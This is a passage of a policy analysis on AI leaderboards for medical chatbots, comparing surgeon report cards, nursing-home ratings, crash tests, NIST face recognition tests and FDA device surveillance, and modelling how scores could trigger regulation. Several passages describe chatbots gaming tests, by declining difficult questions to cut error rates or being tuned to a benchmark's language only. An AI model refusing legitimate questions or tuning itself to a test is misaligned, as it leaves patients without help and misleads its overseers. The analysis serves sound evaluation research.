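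Surgery shifted towards healthier patients. Bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, as measured by their hospital use in the previous year, while heart-attack patients as a whole did not. More heart-attack patients had bypass surgery, but the increase was entirely among those who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients fared worse. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. One version of the analysis also found more deaths among them, but another did not.

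Earlier studies of New York, however, found dramatic improvements in care. Poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients, and highly rated ones gained business. Dranove and colleagues also found a lower death rate when they looked only at patients who had surgery, but they attributed it to the selection of healthier patients. The one clear benefit they found was that severely ill patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals. Their data covered at most the first four years, too short a period for weak surgeons to leave or hospitals to retrain.

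Research by the economist Jonathan Kolstad suggests that publishing scores can work even if customers ignore them. In a 2013 study of Pennsylvania surgeons, he found that they responded about four times as strongly to learning how they compared with colleagues as to the prospect of more business. AI researchers may also dislike seeing their model at the bottom of a safety table, whatever the effect on sales.

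The insurer could copy the surgeons by making its chatbot decline difficult questions. Its error rate would fall, while members with complicated illnesses would get no help. A leaderboard operator can guard against this by using Dranove and colleagues' method of counting everyone who needed care, including the people the chatbot turned away. But an operator who sees only test questions cannot tell what those people did next.

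### Nursing-home stars and crash tests

The US government launched a website for comparing nursing homes in 1998 and added ratings of one to five stars in 2008. The ratings combine state inspections, staffing figures from payroll records and measures of care quality. The homes themselves supply most of the quality data, so a home that reports a resident's broken hip lowers its own rating.

*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), used hospital bills, which the homes did not write, to check how often homes left such injuries out. The bills showed 42,864 falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay in the year to June 2023, according to slides from LTCCC (2026), a coalition that campaigns on long-term care. The homes had failed to report about 18,400 of them. Homes with the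 lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report, so a low rate more often reflected bad records than few falls. The government accepted HHS OIG's two recommendations for improving the data, but HHS OIG still lists both as unimplemented.

Sanghavi and Chen (2023) compared the homes with each other in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*. They examined 98,669 serious falls at 13,179 homes between 2011 and 2017 and found that the homes had reported 60% of the falls.

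| Average for each group | Homes that reported under 50% of falls | Homes that reported over 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays for falls per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Stars for quality, largely self-reported | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Stars for inspections | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Stars for staffing | 2.98 | 3.21 |

The homes that hid more falls scored slightly better on the part of the rating based on their own reports and slightly worse on the parts that others checked. In states where homes reported more of their falls, they tended to report fewer of their pressure ulcers, so a regulator could not simply identify dishonest homes and discount everything they reported.

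The stars have other weaknesses. *Nursing Home Compare Star Rankings and the Variation in Potentially Preventable Emergency Department Visits and Hospital Admissions* reports that a home's starting rating depends on its inspection results relative to other homes in the same state. It found only a weak relationship between stars and preventable hospital visits. *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Five-Star* (Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues, 2020) found that only about half of 10,676 homes ranked similarly under the stars and under a ranking that weighted the measures by what consumers valued. Ho and colleagues cite research in which report cards led patients to choose better-rated nursing homes, but the effect was minimal.

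Car crash ratings avoid the reporting problem because the tester produces the data. The US government has published crash-test results since the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, has run its own tests since the 1990s. Testers generally buy ordinary cars from dealers, crash them at a fixed speed and angle, and measure the forces on dummies. When the Institute checked its ratings against real accidents, it found that drivers of cars with the top rating in one frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest rating. No AI leaderboard has comparable evidence that its scores predict real-world outcomes.

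Manufacturers have nonetheless designed cars for the specific test. In 2012, the Institute began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars. In 2016, it repeated the crash on the passenger's side with seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned the top rating on the driver's side. Only one did as well. The Institute then began rating the passenger's side too. An AI developer could similarly make its model safe for English questions about chest pain and neglect the same questions in Spanish until somebody tests those too.

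Crash ratings supplement binding safety standards. A car that fails the standards is illegal to sell, however many stars it has, and the government can order a recall. The stars give manufacturers a reason to exceed the minimum. When the government's programme began, its frontal crash test used a speed of 35 miles per hour, compared with 30 in the legal standard. Buyers who ignore the stars still get the minimum protection, which a leaderboard alone cannot guarantee.

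Nursing homes have binding standards too, so law alone doesn't explain why crash ratings work better. Independent data matter at least as much. Guha and colleagues argue that effective AI disclosure requires agencies able to identify and verify the relevant information. If a leaderboard ranked chatbots by the number of harmful incidents their owners reported, the insurer with the best complaints system might come last. The health department's method would also help here, because hospital bills can reveal emergencies that a chatbot's owner left out.

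### NIST's face recognition evaluation

The closest government precedent for an AI leaderboard is NIST's face recognition evaluation. NIST has compared face recognition systems in occasional rounds since 2000, and in 2017 it opened a continuing evaluation that developers anywhere can enter for free.

A developer sends NIST a compiled program that follows a standard interface. NIST runs the program on its own computers against images that developers never receive, including police mugshots, visa photographs and pictures from border crossings. NIST then lists the program's accuracy and speed in public tables. Developers can submit a new program only every few months, which limits how much they can learn about the hidden images from their scores.

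The evaluation measures false positives, where the program matches photographs of two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Stricter settings reduce false positives but increase false negatives. An office that unlocks its doors by face recognition should worry more about false positives, because they let strangers in.

Accuracy improved greatly under this system. When searching a large collection of mugshots, the best program failed to find the right person about 4% of the time in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The ranking helped buyers see the improvement and probably encouraged competition, but most of the improvement came from a new kind of neural network. Nobody can say how much publishing the scores contributed, because there is no comparable industry without a leaderboard.

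In 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST reported how the error rates of 189 face recognition programs from 99 developers varied between groups of people. They used about 18 million images of 8 million people. With many programs, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. If such a program wrongly matches one pair in 10,000 for the best-served group, it wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 100 for the worst-served. False positive rates were often highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Several programs from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data mattered. Some of the most accurate search programs showed little difference between the groups tested.

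These findings gave buyers a reason to compare individual products instead of accepting or rejecting the whole technology. NIST now publishes results by demographic group for each program, and government agencies use the evaluation to choose suppliers. NIST sets no pass mark, but Virginia's legislature has written one into law. Police there may use only a product that correctly identified at least 98% of people in a relevant NIST dataset and performed similarly across demographic groups.

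The law cannot ensure that the program submitted for testing is the one in use. US Customs and Border Protection, which compares travellers' faces with their passport photographs, used software from the Japanese company NEC. At a congressional hearing in February 2020, an official said that the agency was still running an older version than the one in NIST's 2019 report and planned to upgrade the following month. Participation is also voluntary, and Amazon did not enter its Rekognition service in the 2019 study, saying that a cloud service was hard to test in NIST's format.

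A good program can also fail because of how people use it. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurred image from a shop's security camera. The police system included programs from two companies whose products NIST had tested. NIST had publicly warned about false positives a month earlier, but the detectives still relied on the blurred image and did not look for better evidence.

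### Whether rankings have changed AI developers

The clearest evidence that public scores changed AI products also comes from face analysis. In 2018, *Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, measured how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ identified a person's gender. The products made far more errors on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. Within about a year, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

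Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31% of the darker-skinned women, and the one from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 23%. This comparison makes it more likely that bad publicity caused the other three companies' improvement, since better technology was available to all five. But five companies are a small sample, and the researchers used the same photographs as before, so part of the improvement may have been specific to that test.

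Language-model developers have also responded to rankings of how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on 100 questions about topics such as training data and risk testing. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, when the average developer disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 questions. By December 2025, the average had fallen to about 40. The researchers had changed some of the questions and companies, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the earlier gain did not guarantee lasting openness.

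There is very little evidence that safety rankings have made language models safer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asks experts to grade companies' safety practices.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

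All five grades improved, but the index's questions changed between editions, and the companies may have been preparing for new rules for AI developers that California and the European Union introduced during 2025. In both 2025 editions, no company earned better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people, the area where a better grade would probably have required the most from them.

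A leaderboard operator could run an experiment to test whether publishing scores leads to improvement. It could test 20 medical chatbots, publish the scores of ten chosen at random, and send the other ten scores only to the chatbots' owners. Six months later, it could test all 20 again on new questions. If the ten with public scores had improved more, publication would be the likely cause. The operator would have to warn the public immediately about any chatbot that gave dangerous advice, even if that spoiled part of the comparison.

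## How the FDA monitors medical devices after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes safety data on medical devices already in use. Regulators call the collection and review of such data postmarket surveillance. Unlike a leaderboard operator, the FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a problem or stop selling the product.

AI devices particularly need this monitoring because the evidence before sale is often thin. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025 to registered prospective trials, which recruit patients and then follow them. Only three had studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled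 Devices*. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often requires no new trial.

| Source of information | What starts it | Who holds the data | What the FDA can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | A death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | The manufacturer or hospital, which reports to the FDA | The reports themselves, and access to complaint files |
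| Voluntary reports | A patient or clinician decides to write | The FDA | Nothing from the writer, but answers from the manufacturer |
| Section 522 studies | An FDA order | The manufacturer | A study, normally of up to three years |
| Recalls | Usually the manufacturer's own decision | The manufacturer, which informs the FDA | A halt to sales and a recall, if serious harm is likely |
| Sentinel, mainly for drugs | A question from the FDA | Insurers and health systems | New studies or warnings, under separate drug laws |

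### Reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions

A manufacturer must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. Hospitals and nursing homes have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions, and doctors' private offices don't have to report anything. Anyone can send a voluntary report through a programme called MedWatch.

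The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year and has long published them in a searchable database called MAUDE. A report does not prove that the device caused the harm. The reports also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counts how often people use each device. If complaints about the insurer's chatbot rose from 10 to 20 a month, the chatbot might have got worse, or twice as many members might be using it.

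Many problems never reach the FDA. In 1986, Congress's auditors estimated that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the agency, and in 1990 Congress required hospitals to report. Late reports are still common. In the *BMJ* in 2025, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined 4.4 million reports from manufacturers, covering September 2019 to the end of 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days, but 9% arrived more than six months after the manufacturer had learned of the event. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Reports can also be mislabeled. In 2021, Christina Lalani and colleagues estimated that about 23% of reports describing a patient's death were labeled as something else, such as a malfunction or injury.

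This system is particularly ill-suited to AI errors. The rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's specifications or to perform as intended. Suppose software for finding tumours on scans is specified to detect 90% of them. It can miss 100 of every 1,000 tumours and still meet its specification. If the detection rate falls to 80%, it will miss 200. A doctor who discovers one missed tumour cannot tell whether it is one of the extra 100, and so has no obvious malfunction to report. Someone can detect the decline only by counting the misses once the final diagnoses are known.

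The reports the FDA receives often contain too little information. In 2024, Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI devices and judged that 25% might involve the AI. Another 35% lacked enough information to tell. In 2025, Boris Babic and colleagues examined reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was not good enough to assess their safety. According to 24x7, a trade magazine on hospital equipment, the American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to change its reporting tools to capture unstable algorithms and differences between a hospital's patients and the training data.

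ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical products, pointed out in August 2026 that nobody centrally tracks how often AI tools in health care produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach a patient.

### Ordered studies and recalls

If reports raise a question that they cannot answer, the FDA can order a study under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The device must be of moderate or high risk and meet at least one of four conditions:

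- its failure would probably have serious health consequences
- many children are likely to use it
- it stays in the body for more than a year
- it supports life outside a hospital or similar facility.

When the FDA orders a study, the manufacturer must propose a plan within 30 days and start the study within 15 months. In January 2012, the FDA began ordering such studies of mesh that surgeons inserted through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse. Most manufacturers stopped selling the mesh instead of studying it. In 2016, the FDA moved the mesh into the highest risk class, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. In April 2019, the FDA ordered the last two manufacturers to stop selling the mesh because their evidence was inadequate.

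The FDA's powers worked in this case, but took seven years. The insurer might replace the model behind its chatbot several times before a study had started. A section 522 order would therefore be better suited to a question about chatbots in general, such as whether patients delay going to hospital, than to a question about one version.

Recalls can be much faster. A recall can involve repairing a product in use as well as returning it, so a software update can count as one. Manufacturers start nearly all recalls themselves. If a manufacturer refuses, and the device will probably cause serious injury or death, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it and warn users. After offering a hearing, the agency can order a recall. The government can also ask a court to seize products or restrict a company's operations.

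Philips' breathing machines show how these powers work when reporting has failed. The machines contained sound-reducing foam that could break down and enter the user's airway. Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips sent the FDA 30 reports that it linked to the foam, none of which described an injury or death. Philips began a recall in June 2021. By the end of 2023, the FDA had received more than 116,000 reports, including 561 reports of deaths.

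The publicity prompted many people to report any illness they thought might be connected, so the later figures do not mean that the foam killed 561 people. But FDA inspectors found records showing that Philips had known about foam problems for years. In March 2022, the agency ordered the company to do more to notify users, and in 2024 a court-approved agreement restricted its sales of new machines until it met a list of conditions. A leaderboard operator could have tested the machines for noise or air pressure, but would have had no right to see the records the inspectors found.

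In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* paper, Branden Lee and colleagues found 182 recalls among 950 AI devices. Only 60 of the devices were recalled, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which is a good reason to monitor new products closely in their first year. A device without a recall isn't necessarily safer, since nobody may have looked for its faults.

### Searching health records with Sentinel

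The FDA uses its Sentinel system to look for problems with drugs without waiting for anyone to report them. Congress called for such a system in 2007. Insurers and health systems arrange their records in a common format, and the FDA sends them a question as a computer program. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers and returns totals, so patients' individual records normally stay where they are. The records cover more than 100 million people.

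An early use of Sentinel involved dabigatran, a blood thinner. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors had long known that the older drug warfarin causes bleeding, so they probably had less reason to report cases in patients taking warfarin. A pilot version of Sentinel compared new users of the two drugs. It found 1.6 cases of stomach or intestinal bleeding per 100,000 days of treatment with dabigatran and 3.5 with warfarin, so the reports alone had been misleading.

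That comparison was also imperfect, because the patients on the two drugs differed. A later FDA study of older patients adjusted for more of these differences and found more bleeding in the stomach and intestines with dabigatran than with warfarin, but less bleeding in the brain and fewer deaths. Even with millions of records, the FDA needed more than one analysis to reach a sound conclusion.

In 2012, Congress told the FDA to extend Sentinel to devices. This has been difficult, partly because an insurance claim usually shows which procedure a patient had but not which model of device the doctor used. In 2023, NESTcc, which coordinates a separate system for evaluating devices, was seeking a contractor to build a "minimally viable" active surveillance system with the FDA (NESTcc, 2023).

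A Sentinel for chatbots would have the same difficulty because, although pharmacies record every prescription, a patient's file rarely shows that they asked a chatbot about chest pain. The insurer is unusually well placed because it has both the conversations and its members' hospital claims. A regulator could ask 20 insurers how many members went to an emergency department within two days of their chatbot advising them to stay at home. They could answer with totals and keep the conversations private.

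### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule works better for hip implants than for software that its maker wants to improve every month. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan lists the planned changes, explains how the manufacturer will test and introduce each one, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

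In 2019, the FDA gave the example of software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on new data to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects unstable patients as well as before. The manufacturer can release a retrained version if it passes the agreed tests. But if the new version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and the manufacturer wants to advertise this, it needs a new review, because the plan did not cover new claims about what the software does.

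The FDA authorised the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly gave it the power to do so, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington. These plans partly address the frequent version changes that make leaderboard scores hard to compare, because the regulator and the manufacturer agree beforehand which changes need which tests.

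The insurer could use such a plan to move its chatbot to a newer model, provided the new version missed no more emergencies than the old one on an agreed test. But the insurer can test a new model before release only if its contract requires the developer to keep the old version available and give notice of changes.

### The 2025 request for comment

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), issued in September, the FDA asked how hospitals, manufacturers and others measure the performance of AI devices in use. It noted that developers currently evaluate many of these devices on past data or static benchmarks, which can establish a baseline but "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

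The agency was concerned about drift, a change in a deployed system's performance over time. Drift can happen even if nobody changes the software. Suppose the insurer's chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions from members under 65 and 80% of questions from older members. If the share of questions from older members rises from 10% to 40%, overall accuracy falls from 93.5% to 89%. A leaderboard that repeats the same questions every month would not show this drop.

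The FDA asked respondents which measures they used, where the data came from, what result would lead them to investigate, and how they divided the work between experts and automated checks. It particularly wanted to hear about methods that already worked at scale in clinics. The FDA did not propose any new rules in the request.

### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI produces new text or images, and a chatbot can receive almost any question and give many different answers, so nobody can test every combination before sale. The paper suggests evaluating these devices somewhat like doctors, who take exams, practise under supervision and face further checks during their careers.

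The amount of evidence would depend on the risk, which the paper divides into how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Advice on treating poison ivy with hydrocortisone ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though the user still decides what to do. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes and summarises much of the text.

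**Benchmarking before sale.** The paper lists ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses, and performing consistently across repeated runs and different groups of patients. Refusing too many legitimate questions also counts as a failure, so the insurer could not pass by making its chatbot avoid difficult cases. The manufacturer would set its pass marks in advance. The experts or AI model marking the answers would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the model being tested.

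The paper warns that public benchmarks can suffer from contamination, saturation and unrepresentative questions. It also says the test should cover the "final user-facing device", as configured for use, and not the underlying model alone. Most public leaderboards would not meet this condition. However, the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could run some of the tests, maintain the datasets or judge the answers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A leaderboard operator with suitable medical questions could do this work under the FDA's supervision.

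**Clinical confirmation.** The paper accepts that benchmarks may not establish how a device will perform with patients. It proposes five further methods, in rising order of rigour:

1. running the device on data from past patients
2. shadow deployment, in which the device processes live cases but staff do not see its outputs
3. conversations with trained actors playing patients
4. clinicians' judgements of how it handled real cases
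5. a prospective clinical study.

Not every device would need a prospective study. Conversations with actors would at least test how people and the chatbot exchange information. In the Oxford study, participants lost much of the benefit of the models' knowledge in that exchange.

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for stronger monitoring after sale. Even if the insurer's chatbot handled 300 test emergencies without a dangerous mistake, its true rate of such mistakes could still be nearly 1%. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%, the FDA would need about 3,000 cases without such a mistake, which would be slow and expensive to collect.

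If the insurer could start with 300 cases, its chatbot would handle another 300 real emergencies in its first three months, at 100 a month. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of emergencies, about three members would get such advice in that time. The insurer would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these mistakes if it reviewed every emergency. Starting with 300 cases may still be worthwhile if the chatbot helps many other people, but it would save the manufacturer money by exposing patients to more risk.

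Under one of the paper's proposals, manufacturers would periodically repeat the premarket tests and compare the results with the original pass marks. This is the paper's closest equivalent to a continuously updated leaderboard, but it compares a device with a fixed standard rather than with rival products. Repeating the tests would catch many harmful software updates, but it would miss performance drift caused by a change in patients, as the FDA's 2025 statement implies.

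A second proposal would have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations. If they read 200 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly conversations at random, they will see about two emergencies. Even if the chatbot mishandles one emergency in 20, they will have only about a 10% chance of seeing a mistake that month. Reviewing many more of the conversations that mention symptoms such as chest pain would improve their chances. The paper also suggests automated monitoring for drift and asks whether AI supervisors could do some of the work.

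**Foundation model files.** Many medical chatbots run on another company's general model, called a foundation model. The paper suggests that developers of these models could voluntarily send the FDA a confidential file describing the model's design, where its training data came from, its known failures in health care, and how they will announce updates. With the developer's permission, manufacturers could refer to this file when they apply for authorisation.

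According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. The FDA concedes that model developers have limited incentive to disclose this information and asks what would make the files useful. Developers may see little reason to share sensitive details for a few medical customers unless those customers start favouring models whose developers disclose them.

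The FDA states that the paper is not draft or final guidance, sets no expectations for applications, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for these ideas. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that the premarket proposals fit existing procedures but that the postmarket ones may need new powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also question the agency's authority over devices that could do a doctor's job. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance, but Covington expects formal policy could take months or years.

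### Competing comments

The paper received more than 500 comments from people who disagreed widely, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for people who work in medical regulation. One dispute is over how much evidence to require before a device is sold. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA authorisation, supports accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a premarket study examines one version of a device in one group of patients months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company.

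Innolitics would gain from an easier route to market, but its point about old versions is sound. However, the FDA may not follow through. Lenz notes that an earlier FDA document already allowed postmarket data to fill some gaps in the evidence, but says that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to agree to this. Manufacturers may also have less incentive to finish monitoring studies once their product is earning money. The FDA could reduce this problem by making the authorisation expire if the data are late, although it might need a new law to do so.

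Respondents also disagree about the tests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to test specific tasks instead of general "competency" and to develop the standards with industry. Task-specific results would be more useful to a regulator than an average, but companies with products to sell should not control the pass marks.

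The Chamber also objected to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it, arguing that a tool that prepares someone for an appointment is less dangerous than one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. This is fair, but the FDA has good reason to presume that software is riskier when it advises patients on urgent symptoms, because they are less able than doctors to spot a wrong answer.

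Responsibility for monitoring is also disputed, and the FDA asked how to divide it among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because, they say, the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The telehealth group ATA Action also called for manufacturer accountability, change control plans, and joint federal and state schemes for supervised trials (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

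Manufacturers know their software best, but they depend on hospitals for data on patient outcomes. Making manufacturers legally responsible would therefore work only if hospitals had to share that data with them, or with an independent body that could combine it.

### ECRI's monitoring contract

The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices and has now hired the nonprofit ECRI to start building such a system for them. The project aims to detect drift and problems with hospital computer systems before they injure patients. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the contract at a conference on 18 November 2026, and ECRI (2026) formally announced it on 3 December. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will recruit US hospitals to a Clinical AI Advisory Group and analyse 12 months of data on how AI devices perform in use. It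 will then publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports.

These dashboards could become the closest equivalent to a public leaderboard based on real use. They should be able to detect changes in patients and in staff behaviour that a fixed set of questions would miss. ECRI gets the data from hospitals, so it doesn't depend on a device manufacturer for access.

The dashboards will not be ready soon. Recruitment runs until March 2027, and if the 12 months of data collection begin only after that, the first full results cannot appear before spring 2028. Schabacker did not give the contract's value or name the participating hospitals in his November talk, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). Hospitals that volunteer may have better technical staff than others, so the results could make devices look safer than they are in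 an average hospital.

ECRI will also have to adjust for differences between patients. Suppose software correctly flags 90% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it. In a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, half of its alerts will be right. Where only 2% have it, about 16% will be right. A dashboard that ranked devices by the share of correct alerts could rank the same software high in one hospital and low in another.

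The contract gives ECRI no enforcement role. If ECRI's data show that a device is getting worse, the FDA must decide whether to use its own powers, though a hospital can stop using the device before then. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide in advance who may override an AI device, suspend its use and approve its return. ECRI has separately extended its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI and has started to receive reports, which could help explain why a score on the dashboard has fallen.

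### What a general-purpose chatbot lacks

The FDA's system relies on a defined product, an intended use, a responsible manufacturer and the power to act. The insurer's chatbot could have all four, but a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT has only some of them.

| What the FDA relies on | The insurer's chatbot, if it counts as a device | A general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A defined product | A chosen model with fixed instructions, documents and filters | A service whose model, tools and settings change often |
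| An intended use | Advising members about symptoms | Almost any task |
| A responsible manufacturer | The insurer or its supplier | A known developer without a device manufacturer's duties |
| Power to act | The FDA's powers over devices | No FDA device powers unless a function counts as a device |

The missing intended use matters most because, under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. Innolitics quotes the FDA as saying it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". So if the insurer's chatbot and a general one gave a member the same dangerous answer about chest pain, the FDA's rules might cover only the insurer's. The discussion paper does not settle which functions count as devices, and it says that some or all current uses of generative AI in health care may fall outside the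 focus of the agency's oversight.

The FDA chooses not to enforce most of these rules for some low-risk software that counts as a device, such as medication reminders. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that the FDA doesn't expect the manufacturers of these products to apply for review or register the device.

A developer can give a chatbot a narrower purpose. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc that uses a language model to talk with patients under a clinician's supervision. The product follows a fixed medical protocol, and the regulator can check whether it does so. The Congressional Research Service had found no authorised generative AI device, so any authorised products of this kind are very new.

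Without an intended use, it is also unclear what counts as a malfunction. If a general chatbot gives bad advice about chest pain, neither its developer nor a hospital has a specification to compare the answer with, and the device rules probably don't require anyone to report it. The regulator also has no agreed set of medical tasks for re-testing the chatbot. A public leaderboard could still test every general chatbot on the same medical questions, including chatbots whose developers say they aren't intended for medical use. This makes leaderboards more valuable for general chatbots than for authorised devices.

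## How a score could trigger legal action

A leaderboard can test general-purpose chatbots that fall outside the FDA's device rules, but its operator cannot order anyone to fix them. Officials can, if the law lets them act on the result. They might use a bad score only to decide which firms to investigate, or they might take the product off the market because of it. A score with more serious consequences for a firm must be more reliable, and the firm should have more opportunity to contest it.

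### Four legal uses of a score

| Legal use | What happens to the insurer | Reliability needed | Procedure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to look | The regulator asks for its complaint records | Better than choosing firms at random | A written reason for choosing this firm |
| Evidence in an investigation | The regulator weighs the score alongside complaints and hospital claims | A known product version, a known margin of error and saved answers | The insurer sees the evidence and can reply |
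| Rebuttable presumption | The law treats the chatbot as unsafe unless the insurer shows otherwise | Evidence that the score predicts harm, and a second test that confirms it | A published pass mark, and time and access for a counter-test |
| Automatic penalty or ban | The insurer pays a fine or switches the chatbot off | Almost no false alarms | A precise rule in law and a quick appeal to a court |

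Drink-driving law in England and Wales uses test results in several of these ways. A failed roadside breath test gives the police grounds for an arrest. The evidence for a prosecution usually comes from a more accurate machine at the police station. The driver gives two samples, and the court uses the lower reading. A convicted driver normally loses their licence. This near-automatic penalty depends on an approved machine, a limit fixed by Parliament and decades of research linking alcohol to crashes, and no AI leaderboard has equivalents of all three.

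How sure a regulator should be before it acts depends on the costs of being wrong. If B is the harm it prevents by acting against an unsafe product, and C is the cost of acting against a safe one, it should act when

probability that the product is unsafe > C / (C + B)

Suppose acting against an unsafe chatbot prevents $500,000 of harm. Asking for records costs a safe firm $5,000, so a 1% chance that the chatbot is unsafe is enough to justify asking. Suspending a safe chatbot costs the insurer and its members $2 million, so the regulator should be at least 80% sure a chatbot is unsafe before suspending it.

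### A monthly trigger

Suppose a regulator lets medical chatbots fail at most 5% of cases. Every month it tests each chatbot on 500 new cases and flags any that fails 35 or more. A chatbot exactly at the limit will fail 25 on average, but about 3% of the time it will fail 35 or more by chance. With 20 such chatbots, the regulator runs 240 tests a year and gets about seven false alarms. Each chatbot has a 31% chance of at least one false alarm during the year.

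Seven false alarms would do little damage if each led only to a request for records, but a lot if each led to a ban. Chatbots well below the limit are much less likely to trigger a false alarm, and one that fails 3% of cases will almost never reach 35 failures.

The regulator can reduce false alarms by running a confirmatory test on fresh cases before it takes drastic action. The table compares two versions of this second test. One uses 500 cases and again sets the threshold at 35 failures, and the other uses 2,000 cases and sets it at 120.

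| True failure rate | Flagged by the monthly test | Flagged, then confirmed on 500 cases | Flagged, then confirmed on 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (allowed) | 3% | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| 6% | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| 7% | 52% | 28% | 51% |
| 8% | 82% | 67% | 82% |
| 10% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

Either confirmatory test cuts the seven false alarms a year to about one every five years. The smaller test clears many chatbots that really are over the limit, while the larger one clears few of those that fail 7% or more. The larger test would add about 14,500 cases a year to the 120,000 in the monthly tests, since the regulator runs it only after a flag.

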